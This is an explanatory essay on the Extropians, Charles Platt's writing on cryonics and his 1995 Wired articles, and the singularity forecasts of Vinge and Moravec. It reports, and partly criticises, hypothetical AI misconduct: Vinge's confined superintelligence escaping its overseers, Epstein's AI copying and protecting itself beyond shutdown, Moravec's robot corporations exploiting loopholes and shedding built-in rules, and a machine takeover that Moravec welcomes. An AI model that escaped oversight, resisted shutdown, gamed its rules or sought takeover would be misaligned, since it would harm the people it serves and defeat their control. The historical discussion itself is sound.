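# Charles Platt, the Extropians and Damien Broderick's "The Spike"

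## Who were the Extropians, and what did they expect of intelligent machines?

The Extropians were a loose association of philosophers, programmers and scientists, many of them in California, who gathered around the philosopher Max More from 1988 and were most active in the 1990s. They held a form of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They were interested in drugs against ageing, digital money, space colonies and cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They also often discussed machines that would outthink their makers. Charles Platt, a science fiction novelist and journalist, put questions to them in their own magazine and wrote about superhuman machines for Wired. In 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick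 published *The Spike*, one of the first popular books about the prospect of such machines.

### The magazine, the list and the Institute

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. McClellan (1995) reports in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper the Observer, that More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s and became the first European to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity, took a surname that would remind him to keep improving, and met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They published the first issue of their magazine, Extropy, in late summer 1988. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the print run at fifty copies. The title was coined as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More used it to mean a system's intelligence, order,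 vitality and capacity to grow.

An email list followed in 1991. Accounts differ on when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that ran the conferences. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990, while *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gives 1992. The magazine supports the later date. Its ninth issue, which came out in July 1992, included a notice headed "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches", according to a contents list on Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*.

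The group was small. In March 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list, and More admitted that the Institute was only just scraping by. Still, Bostrom recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-nineties, though he says the quality of postings to such lists varied greatly. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) cites a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of the Extropians who answered were men and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

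Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* gives the programmes of the five Extro conferences the Institute held in California between 1994 and 2001. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first, in Sunnyvale in spring 1994, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave it at the second, in Santa Monica in June 1995. Eric Drexler, who had argued for building machines atom by atom, gave the keynote in San Jose in August 1997. The Berkeley meeting of August 1999 dealt mostly with ageing and genetics. In June 2001, again in San Jose, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote titled "The Singularity Is Near".

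### What the Principles imply for AI

More set out the group's common ground in a short manifesto that he kept revising. The January 1996 version, *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), has five headings. "Boundless expansion" means seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and removing political and other obstacles. "Self-transformation" means experimenting on one's own body and mind at one's own risk. "Dynamic optimism" means expecting good outcomes and working for them, which More contrasts with faith that God or the state will provide. "Intelligent technology" supplies the means. "Spontaneous order" is the claim that voluntary exchange, above all in markets, coordinates people better than any plan.

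Under the fourth heading, More includes artificial intelligence in a long list of things that will speed the change, along with genetic engineering, virtual reality and links between nerves and computers. He does not present it there as a rival to people. He expects people to develop alongside their machines and end by "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". The question of who controls the machines hardly comes up, because the people who merge with them gain their powers.

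The fifth heading bears on AI too, though More wrote it about economies. He rejects "central control by self-proclaimed experts" because, he argues, no group of experts can understand anything as complex as a society. The same reasoning would rule out a licensing board for AI, or a government laboratory with a monopoly on it. More does favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but his hostility to regulators means that the developers themselves have to provide the care. More (1998) is milder in the next version, *The Extropian Principles*. He replaces "spontaneous order" with "open society", endorses the rule of law and narrows his objection to *coercive* central control, but he still distrusts experts.

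### Uploading and the robot surgeon

The 1996 Principles name "uploading", or moving a personality out of its biological body into something better, as one long-term way of defeating death. Most Extropians would have known the idea from Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) is among the first ten titles on the reading list that More attached to the Principles. Platt's novel about uploading, *The Silicon Man*, is further down the list, among the fiction.

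Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an essay adapted from the book, begins by saying that a long life loses its point if people must spend it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He argues that genetic engineering would not help enough, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and no breeding will bring them near the speed of electronics. Putting a human brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before, so he looks for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

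He imagines an operation in which the patient is awake, with only the skull anaesthetised, and a computer with no program to run stands beside the table. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and detecting the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the living tissue, and adjusts it until its output matches the tissue's almost perfectly.

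While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the now-redundant layer, and moves to the next. At the end the skull is empty and the computer runs the whole mind. The surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient sees through new eyes.

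Believers take two ideas from this story. The first is that the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, so there seems to be no moment at which anybody died. The second is that a person is a pattern of activity, which can survive a change of material as long as every part goes on doing its job. Believers have to rely more on the second idea, because other proposed methods would interrupt the patient's train of thought. Bostrom describes one that cuts a brain into thin slices, images them under microscopes, reconstructs the network and runs it on a supercomputer.

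The main reason for doubt is that a program can be copied, which Moravec counts as a benefit. Suppose the surgeon loads the finished mind into two machines. Both wake up with the same childhood memories and answer to the patient's name, but from then on they lead different lives. They cannot both be the one person who came in for surgery, and nothing marks out either as the real one. A doubter will say that a single machine with the same inner workings is also just an excellent replica, and that the patient died in surgery. Moravec responds by loosening the idea of a self. He expects copies to merge their memories, with each other and with strangers, until life, death and identity "lose their present meaning". A reader who wanted uploading in order to go on living may find that hard to accept.

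The button also does not settle whether the program feels anything. The surgeon has already tuned the program to send the same signals as the tissue, and the patient's report of noticing no difference depends on those signals, so the report would be the same whether or not any experience had been lost. Transhumanists disagreed about this, and Bostrom records differing views on whether an upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive. More was hopeful. He told McClellan that he liked his body a great deal, and that people would go on wanting bodies but with "their brains replaced with something more effective".

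Moravec had close ties to the group as a contributor and honoured guest. More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue of Extropy, and the magazine printed two of Moravec's articles, *Time Travel and Computing* (1992) and *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993). More also edited the proceedings of the first conference, which include Moravec's paper *The Age of Robots* (1994). In September 1996 More told the list, in *Moravec interview in Rage*, about a conversation with Moravec that he had published in a magazine of nude photographs and technology journalism. Goertzel calls Moravec "an Extropian stalwart and hero", and Hughes calls him a board member. Hughes is the only source for the board seat, since the Institute's conference page describes Moravec only as a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

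Moravec was also much harsher than More. In a 1993 exchange that Goertzel reprints, the critic Mark Dery asked him what robots would do to society. Moravec answered that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

### Vinge's singularity and More's surge

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought the outcome might be just as bad, and it troubled him more. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a NASA symposium that March, uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our old models of the future stop working. Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Engineers may build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users may "wake up" as a superhuman mind. People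 may become so closely linked with computers that the two together count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists may improve the human brain itself. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years.

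Vinge takes the argument for the runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, who made it in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work will design better machines than people can. Those machines will design better ones still, and each round should take less time than the last. Vinge compares this to the gap between people and animals. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials at far higher speed would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals.

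Drexler thought people could confine such a mind and examine its results before using them. But Vinge asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so a prisoner who needed a few years to find a way out would leave them only a couple of minutes to notice. This prisoner has only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a human sort of mind running at high speed. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's, and a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never produce one human insight.

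The argument is vivid, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, and Vinge does not say why a machine would. He also argues against building rules into the machine, saying that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted version, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. Companies and armies may well behave that way, but this does not show that the rules would fail in a machine that had them.

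Vinge and More also disagree about competition. Vinge holds that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely lets somebody else gain it. He sees the decentralised striving that More praises as spontaneous order as the reason nobody can stop these advances. He thought human extinction was possible, and that a worse outcome was conceivable, in which minds roughly equal to ours are kept as components of larger ones.

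More responded to Vinge's idea in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did so, Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians list. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, More accepted that superintelligence may come but doubted that it would change the world overnight. He argued that each further gain in intelligence might take years or decades. Even a mind that appeared suddenly would need money and the cooperation of others, and would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses, he pointed out, had used computers for decades before productivity began to show the gains. He thought the most likely route was a closer union of people and machines, which would spread the new abilities widely. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. His manifesto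 also moved away from the Singularity. In the 1996 version he wrote that accelerating development leads, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity, but the matching sentence in the 1998 version mentions only the acceleration.

More's objection is strong against the sudden runaway described in the 1993 essay, but weaker against the narrower position Vinge took during the debate. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible after some more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than any before. Neither claim depends on speed. More's reply also does not resolve the question of confinement, since a superintelligence that has to work through the economy would still need to share its human partners' goals.

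Many on the list were closer to Vinge on timing than their founder was. In the 2002 poll that Hughes cites, respondents on average expected the next upheaval that would radically reshape humanity's future in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected steady acceleration with no such event. But they did not share Vinge's dread. Hughes found that when somebody raised the possibility of catastrophe, others usually dismissed it as easy to fix or worth the risk. Still, the Institute had Vinge speak at its 1999 conference, and the programme for June 2001 included a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". One of the speakers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian who was trying to design a program that could rewrite its own code to make itself smarter.

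## What was Platt's place among the Extropians?

Platt was an ally of the Extropians rather than a member. He signed up to have his body frozen by Alcor, the cryonics firm that More had joined, wrote a novel about uploading that More reviewed, and worked for years with people who wrote for Extropy. But he referred to Extropians as a group that didn't include him, often sounding like an outside reporter, and there is no sign that he joined their Institute.

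Platt's name occurs twice in Reboil's contents list for the magazine. More reviewed *The Silicon Man* in the eighth issue, and the thirteenth carried Platt's *Two Questions for Extropians* with a response by More. Platt was probably not an Extropian himself, since he was putting questions to them, but More evidently thought the questions deserved an answer in print. It was Platt's only article in seventeen issues, while J. Storrs Hall had six, mostly about nanotechnology. A 2023 retrospective, *A double feature on the extropians*, names eight prominent members and leaves Platt out. The omission is weak evidence, since the eight are people as well known as Minsky and Yudkowsky.

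### A man copied against his will

*The Silicon Man* came out in 1991. The publisher's page, Hachette's *The Silicon Man*, lists nominations for two science fiction prizes, the John W. Campbell and Philip K. Dick awards. Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor* (2015), a review of a later edition, outlines the plot. In Long Beach, California, in 2030, FBI agent James Bayley investigates illegal activity around LifeScan, a project the government funds to get artificial intelligence for military use. He discovers that the scientist Rosalind Finch and her team have gone rogue and will kill to protect a far more ambitious scheme. They have learned to copy a human mind into a computer. When Bayley gets too close, they capture him and copy his mind.

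Science fiction writers have long used uploading as a way of cheating death, as the media scholar Paul Levinson noted in *Years and Years 1.6 (Finale)* (2019), a post about a television drama. Levinson had reviewed Platt's novel in 1993 and was struck by how little its LifeScan team needs to understand. The team has a contract to create artificial intelligence, and does so by scanning a man's brain neuron by neuron and simulating what it finds, without knowing how some of it works. One character compares this to an audio recorder, which can copy a piece of music without understanding harmony. Levinson thought the analogy imperfect, because a mind regulates itself and produces new thoughts, and music does neither. Unlike a recording, a copied brain has to respond to things the original never met, so the scan must also capture how each neuron would behave in new conditions. The shortcut still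 appeals to anyone who doubts that programmers will soon write a mind from scratch.

The copy is what Platt calls an infomorph. It does not age, and the computer can supply it with convincing simulations of food, sex and an evening breeze. Dery, the critic who had questioned Moravec about robots, admitted that it was fun to imagine himself as an infomorph, but he said that what Bayley loses had never stopped haunting him. Bayley realises that he is now a pattern in computer memory and will never again hold his wife and child "in arms of flesh". Unlike Bayley, Moravec's patient volunteers for surgery and can test the program by pressing a button.

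Platt also makes the killing of the old body a legal and moral problem. Levinson asks whether, if the copy is as good as the original, killing the body counts as murder when it is involuntary and suicide when it is voluntary. He finds a harder case in the novel, where the uploaded mind orders the death of the body it came from. That is suicide only if the mind in the computer and the person in the body are the same individual. Levinson doubts that even a perfect copy could be quite the same individual, because the original was unique until it was copied. Copying therefore destroys the original's uniqueness, which is one of the things it was meant to preserve.

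The infomorphs also do not control the machine they run on. One observes that they cannot alter the hardware from inside, any more than a tape recording can alter its own tape. Levinson concludes that they need people outside to make repairs. Those people could also switch the machine off. More expected people to gain their machines' powers by merging with them, but Bayley, who has merged with a machine about as completely as anyone could, has become a prisoner as a result.

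Near the end Platt relaxes the rule. Infomorphs spread through computer networks until they can control events outside, and an infomorph who misses the physical world can rent a vehicle and "pipe your mind into it". The economist Dave Burns (1991) reviewed *The Silicon Man* for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society and liked it enough to nominate it for the society's Prometheus award. He was glad that Platt wrote no political diatribes but thought the turn against authority came too suddenly in the last chapter. He also expected even sympathetic readers to balk at "an instance of absolute power failing to corrupt". That complaint is fair. Platt had seen more clearly than More that an uploaded person needs protection from whoever runs the computer, but he relied on that person's good character to provide it.

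### One chance in ten thousand

Platt's closest link with the Extropians was cryonics. In 1988 his friend Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, phoned to say he had visited Alcor in Riverside, California, and thought its people might be on to something. In *My Background in Cryonics*, Platt (2019) recalls that he was sceptical but got a magazine to take an article and visited Alcor himself. Its president, Mike Darwin, showed him round. Platt asked every question he could think of and left convinced that revival was possible, given ideal conditions and plausible advances in nanotechnology.

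He then considered what could go wrong. The firm might go bankrupt or fall into hostile hands, the equipment might fail, a war might destroy everything, or legislators might ban the practice. He might die alone and not be found until his brain had decayed. From all this, he guessed that a frozen patient had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revival. A few weeks later he sent Alcor $20 for an associate membership, and eventually he took out life insurance and signed the papers.

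More's "dynamic optimism" meant expecting a good outcome and working for it, whereas Platt worked for one he did not expect. In 1991 he wrote a one-page piece for the magazine Omni about his decision to sign up, and heard that it had brought Alcor more enquiries than any other item of publicity. He then proposed a competition with a free freezing as the prize, and Omni (1993) ran his article about it in the January issue. Contestants had only to write a page on why they wanted Alcor to preserve them. Omni's publicity department estimated that news of the contest reached 30 million people. Slightly more than 300 entered, or about one in 100,000. Platt concluded that most people did not want cryonics even as a gift.

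After a group split from Alcor to form the CryoCare Foundation, Platt was its vice-president for three years and later its president. He was president by the second quarter of 1998, when he began a column called "Reality Check" in Cryonics, Alcor's magazine. In the first instalment he called his 1991 ideas for promoting cryonics naive and "laughably wrongheaded". He also described the typical convert as a stubborn idealist whose faith in science comes from science fiction novels and popular magazines. He rejoined Alcor in 2001, after CryoCare had gone out of business, and then ran its emergency team for six months. By 2010 he had decided that all this work had failed to raise the odds above 1 in 10,000.

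Several of his colleagues also wrote for Extropy. Platt's memoir ends with thanks to 41 people, including Benford, the Alcor founder Fred Chamberlain, the physician Steve Harris, Mike Perry and Peter Voss. All five had articles in the magazine, and Ralph Whelan, whom Platt also thanks, drew illustrations for it. Platt's circle and the Extropians' clearly overlapped, though contributing to Extropy did not make Platt or any of these colleagues an Extropian. The December issue of Cryonics (1991) carried regular columns by Perry, More and H. Keith Henson. Henson had co-written an Extropy article on how to "sell" cryonics, and Platt had published his own suggestions on that subject in Cryonics that January.

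Platt also thanks More, second from last on the list. He put the names in roughly historical order, so he was probably thanking More for help in later years. By 2013 More was running Alcor, according to the notes on the editors in his anthology with Vita-More. The memoir is therefore good evidence that Platt worked with people close to the Extropians in the 1990s, but it gives little evidence that he worked with More, their founder, at that time.

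### What reached the Extropians list

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. It does not cover the list's first five years, during which Extropy printed Platt's article. Web searches of the archive for his name, his email address and his usual subjects find no messages that he sent to the list, only messages that other people had copied from CryoNet, a mailing list for cryonicists. Such searches can miss posts, and Platt may have written a few, but a regular contributor would probably have shown up.

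In one of the copied messages, from October 1999, Platt was replying to Robert Ettinger, a pioneer of cryonics, who had said on CryoNet that the movement contained far fewer unbalanced people than one might expect. Platt wrote that "as a journalist" he had visited many subcultures, from Mensa to militias, and had met more misfits in cryonics than anywhere else. He had given up on recruitment meetings for Alcor's New York chapter because some of the old members frightened off the newcomers. John Grigg (1999) passed this on in *My thoughts on Charles Platt's comments on certain types of people* to amuse Extropians who did not get CryoNet. Grigg did not explain who Platt was, so he presumably expected them to know.

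The message is also a reason not to read too much into Platt's tone. He wrote about cryonicists as an outsider might, although he had been a cryonicist for a decade and had led one of their organisations. His detachment from Extropians might have been a similar pose.

A quarrel in February 2000 makes that less likely. Billy Brown, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had argued that people who signed up for cryonics had very good odds of being adequately preserved however they died, because future nanotechnology would be able to repair any physical damage. He compared a scrambled brain to an encrypted message. He wrote that burning a brain destroys the information in it, but dropping a rock on it does not.

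Platt (2000) replied scathingly in *Charles Platt responds to Billy Brown on CryoNet Message #13281* that old people often die alone and that accident victims usually go to autopsy, which delays the freezing by more than a day. Even with a team waiting at the bedside, the brain can be short of oxygen before the heart stops. An encrypted message is a single line of characters, he argued, whereas a brain is a three-dimensional structure that a repairer could put back together in a vast number of ways. Many of these would seem to make sense but would not recreate the person who died, and with no earlier record of the neurons, nobody could tell which was right.

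Platt called his opponent "Extropian Billy Brown" and blamed Brown's attitude for the decline of cryonics over the previous fifteen years. He considered Drexler's *Engines of Creation* one of the most important books of recent decades but also a disaster for the movement, because it persuaded readers that nanotechnology would fix everything and they stopped trying to improve the procedures. Instead, he said, they sat in comfort and swapped messages about their immortality, which would arrive "shortly after the impending singularity". In the same passage he counted himself among the ageing people who still did the work. He included himself when he mocked cryonicists, but not when he mocked Extropians.

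Eugene Leitl, who had copied the message to the list, admitted there that Platt had been harsh but blamed "a long history" of provocation. Brown (2000), in *RE*, took the message in good humour but did not change his view. He thought that people who study brain damage all day become too gloomy about repair, and that Platt sounded like the cryobiologists who dismiss cryonics altogether. He argued that experts in cryptography, image processing and archaeology routinely recover more than a layman would expect, and that future repairers would have much more intelligence as well as more computing power.

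That helps only if the information is still there. If two different brains could leave the same debris, no intelligence, however great, could work out which one it came from. Brown assumed that this rarely happens, while Platt, who had looked at electron micrographs of frozen tissue, thought the damage was about as random as it could be. Neither could prove their view, but Platt's practical complaint holds either way, because someone has to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen until repair is possible.

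### Thirty years of promises

Platt had been suspicious of dates for some time. His remark about thirty years of promises led Vinge, in 1993, to commit to a window of 2005 to 2030. Naming the years met the objection that a forecast always thirty years ahead can never be proved wrong.

Platt was also commenting on the forecasters' record, and giving specific years does not answer that. Vinge's essay itself quotes an example from that record, I. J. Good's statement from the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which had seven years left when Vinge wrote.

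Vinge expected better luck because computer hardware was steadily improving. He reports that most participants at a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Vinge's own range of twelve to thirty-seven years was similar. But some at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines of the day short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if they were right, the singularity might never come.

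In late 2026, the window for Vinge's forecast has about four years left. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, which would bring the forecast close to coming true just in time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. On that timetable, Platt's complaint would still apply for years.

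## What did Platt tell Wired's readers about superhuman machines?

In 1995 Platt gave Wired's readers two very different pictures of artificial intelligence. In April he described a contest in which five chat programs could barely stick to a subject. In October he profiled Hans Moravec, who expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then take our place. Platt explained Moravec's forecasts clearly and asked him what would stop such machines from cheating, but Moravec had only a partial answer.

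Wired started in January 1993, and Platt was a senior writer there until 2001. The magazine's paid circulation rose from 90,000 at the end of 1993 to an estimated 300,000 in April 1996, so a 1995 article could reach several hundred times as many people as the Extropy Institute had members.

### The most human human

The April article was about the Loebner Prize, a contest based on a 1950 proposal by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing suggested that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a free exchange of typed messages. In 1991 Hugh Loebner, whose company made portable disco dance floors, offered $100,000 of his own money for the first program that could fool ten judges through three hours of unrestricted conversation. No program could come close, so Loebner also gave $2,000 a year to the most human-seeming entry and let each programmer limit the conversation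 to one topic of their choice.

In *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?*, Platt describes taking part in the fourth contest, at California State University, San Marcos. He was one of five people who sat at terminals as a standard for the programs to compete with. Ten judges, all journalists, questioned the five people and five programs from another room, moving to a new topic after eight minutes. Each judge then ranked all ten from most to least human and marked where the people seemed to end and the programs begin.

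Platt had picked cryonics as his topic because he was then vice-president of CryoCare, but he soon worried that it would make him look like a "nerdy weirdo". The first judge asked him how cryonics differed from cryogenics. He couldn't think of a human-sounding answer to such a dry question, so he decided to be irritable. He told the judge to stop asking boring questions, and within minutes they were trading insults. When another judge asked what cryonics was for, Platt said he hoped to wake up among people too highly evolved to ask stupid questions.

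The judges rated Platt the "most human human" of the five people. Linda Tontini, a friendly local reporter he had expected to win, came last among them, and three judges took her for a program. Platt gave her his prize, a life-size cardboard figure from Star Trek.

None of the programs convinced anybody. The best one, by Thomas Whalen, had only about 380 possible replies. Whalen was building a system for the Canadian government to give shy people advice about sex. The worst program had 3,000 replies but could not select one that fitted the question. In the transcript, it answers four different questions with the same remark about the heat on Venus. Its fifteen-year-old author, Jimmy Lin, called it "a bag of tricks". Platt concluded that, for the time being, there was no risk of a program successfully simulating our humanness.

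He also mentioned a Harvard computational linguist, almost certainly Stuart Shieber, who had complained that the prize encouraged tricks instead of real AI. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that the technology was not ready for it. Platt's victory supports Shieber's criticism, because a test that rewards one person for rudeness and nearly fails another for good manners measures intelligence poorly. The same doubt remains now that programs are better. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who has tested modern language models, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that machines can now pass the test, and that it increasingly measures how humanlike they seem.

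The article ends with Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, predicting that a true AI would want to copy and protect itself. Its creators would make copies for safekeeping, and customers would buy more. Then somebody would slightly alter one of these copies, and it would multiply a millionfold through the network with hardly anyone noticing. Epstein thought there would be no way to switch the copies off. Platt wrote that this sounded like a doomsday scenario and asked whether the danger bothered him, and Epstein replied, "I just find a challenge."

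Epstein did not explain why a program would want to protect itself, and Vinge's story of the machine that wants to escape has much the same gap. But the early steps of Epstein's scenario do not depend on what the machine wants. People would make the copies for ordinary commercial reasons, and a careless or malicious customer could carry out the other early steps.

### From washing machine to equal

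Six months later, in Wired's October 1995 issue, Platt profiled Moravec, who thought machines would overtake people within half a century. "Superhumanism" begins with Moravec building a toy robot from scrap metal at the age of ten. When another student at his high school insisted that no machine could ever be truly human, Moravec asked at what point a person would stop being human if someone replaced their neurons one at a time with artificial parts. This was an early form of his story about the robot surgeon. Elon University reproduces this passage and several others from the profile in a database of predictions.

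Moravec had already set out a timetable in *The Age of Robots*, a paper he wrote in June 1993 that later appeared in the proceedings of the first Extropian conference. He repeated it in February 1995 in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995). Platt's profile describes the same stages, at about 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040.

The timetable depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Moravec started with the retina, because scientists understood its circuits better than those of any other large part of the human nervous system. He compared how it detects edges and motion with how robot vision programs did the same job, and concluded that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match it. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him ten trillion a second, as much as ten thousand average supercomputers of the day could do. Computers had been getting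 a thousand times more powerful every twenty years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach that speed in about 27 years, and computers cheap enough to put in a robot would follow.

The weak point is the scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain does no more computing for its size than the retina does. Nobody knew whether that was true. The estimate also covers only hardware. Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, with engineers adding abilities a few at a time, roughly in the order animals evolved them.

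The robots due by 2010 would have about the brain power of a reptile. They would be roughly human in size and shape, so they could climb stairs and handle everyday objects, and they would run programs for jobs such as housecleaning, weeding or cooking particular dishes. But they could not learn new skills, and Moravec said they would have "the personality of a washing machine". If one got stuck because part of the kitchen was too cramped, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or get new software.

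A robot of 2020, with thirty times the computing power, would make some false starts in the same kitchen and then probably find its own way round the problem. It would learn by repeating what worked and dropping what did not. Moravec saw that this made robots harder to predict, because the programs that shaped their behaviour would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Some robots might endanger the people testing them, so he wanted manufacturers to try the programs in simulation first.

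Moravec told Platt that by 2030 each robot would carry a simulator. It could rehearse a new task many times before moving, see that an action was about to go wrong and reconsider, or learn a job by watching somebody do it. By 2040 it would also reason about what it simulated and understand ordinary language. If someone told it the bath was running, it would foresee the overflow and go to turn off the tap. Its owner could give it goals as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". By then, Moravec said, "there will be no job people can do better than robots".

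In late 2026 the timetable looks too slow for software and too fast for robots in the home. Moravec did not expect machines to understand language well until after 2030, but the essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, notes that language models already write, program and reason well. Gwern also calls Moravec's 1988 forecast of the price of computing power "remarkably accurate". The all-purpose robot housecleaner, however, is at least sixteen years late, and Gwern describes robotics as still confined to the factory. Moravec had warned that seeing and moving are much harder for machines than reasoning, but he did not expect programs to learn so much about the everyday world from text, without the experience of robots to guide them.

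### Taxes and loopholes

If robots do every job better than people, companies no longer need employees, and people no longer have wages. In the profile, Moravec proposes taxing the automated companies to support everyone. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he describes the result as retirement from birth. The plan works only if the companies keep paying the tax and obeying the law with nobody inside them to hold responsible, so Moravec wanted to build the laws into the machines that would run them.

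Platt asked whether the machines would steal from each other, cheat on their taxes, and look for loopholes in their instructions, as businesses already do with federal regulations. According to the excerpt in Elon University's database, Moravec admitted it was always possible that "some kind of malfunction will produce a rogue corporation". He proposed that law-abiding companies should suppress the rogues, by economic means or by force, and that the built-in laws should make dangerously large companies break up.

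This does not quite answer the question. A company that exploits a loophole may be following its program exactly. It would then not be malfunctioning, and law-abiding companies would have no grounds for suppressing it. If they run on the same built-in laws, they have the same loophole and may prefer to use it themselves. Someone would have to notice that the rule no longer served its purpose and rewrite it, against the interests of companies much cleverer than the people they support.

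Moravec's own paper, *The Age of Robots*, gives reason to expect trouble. It described future factory computers that would take a goal and work out a sequence of actions to reach it, in the way a program proves a theorem. Given enough time, Moravec wrote, such a program finds a solution if there is one, with whatever "generality, subtlety and deviousness is required". He was thinking of robots that assemble other robots, but such a program could also find devious ways to pay less tax.

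Moravec conceded to Platt that the system was unstable. He thought it could last for a while on Earth, where companies would share markets and watch one another, but he did not expect it to hold once robot industry moved into space.

### Swift and painless

The companies would have good business reasons to go. In a later account of his ideas, The Futurist (1999) describes robot corporations that compete for market share by looking for sources of power around the solar system, mining asteroids and building factories in space. They would repair, reproduce and redesign themselves. A company that dropped an expensive rule when it redesigned itself would have an advantage over one that kept it, and tax collectors would be too far away to intervene.

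According to the profile, Moravec expected the machines in space to make themselves as small as possible, to save raw materials for better brains. They would form a "cyberspace" in which minds compete by spreading their own ways of thinking. From outside it would be a region of space "glowing warmly", with a shell of robots expanding towards Earth and hardly anything large enough for people to see. With nobody to hold them back, these minds would soon overtake the machines on Earth, and eventually they would want the planet for themselves.

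Moravec told Platt, in a passage that Elon University also records, that he did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions", and he welcomed the prospect. Platt, who calls him "ever the optimist", reports that he believed "the takeover will be swift and painless", because the machines would be so far beyond us that we would not realize what was happening. He expected them to find human history interesting and remember us as their ancestors.

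The reassurance is weak. Animals do not understand the people who clear a forest, but they suffer when they lose it. A takeover would be painless only if it were very quick or if the machines took care to prevent suffering, and Moravec gives no reason to expect either. The machines' interest in history would not save anyone, since historians can study people who are dead. The headline's claim that "the Robots Will Love Us" is much more comforting than anything in this part of the article.

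Platt told Wired's readers that others found all this appalling. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose, in an essay for the New York Review of Books, had twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. The reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". These critics strongly disliked the future Moravec described, but their remarks don't identify a flaw in his reasoning. Platt's question about loopholes is a stronger objection, because he accepts the robots and the companies and asks only whether the rules would hold.

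### Platt's words and Moravec's

The most quoted line in the profile is Platt's paraphrase of Moravec's view that our extinction in our present form is "the best thing we could hope for". Elon University names Moravec as the predictor but correctly classes the passage as a paraphrase. In a question to Moravec, Gwern mistakenly says that Moravec "once wrote" those words, and links to Platt's Wired article.

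The paraphrase may be fair, but Moravec was more guarded in his own paper. In the abstract of *The Age of Robots* he said that, depending on one's point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. The second description would suit the Extropians, who wanted people to survive by becoming machines. Platt combined the two descriptions, calling our extinction in our present form "the ultimate form of human transcendence".

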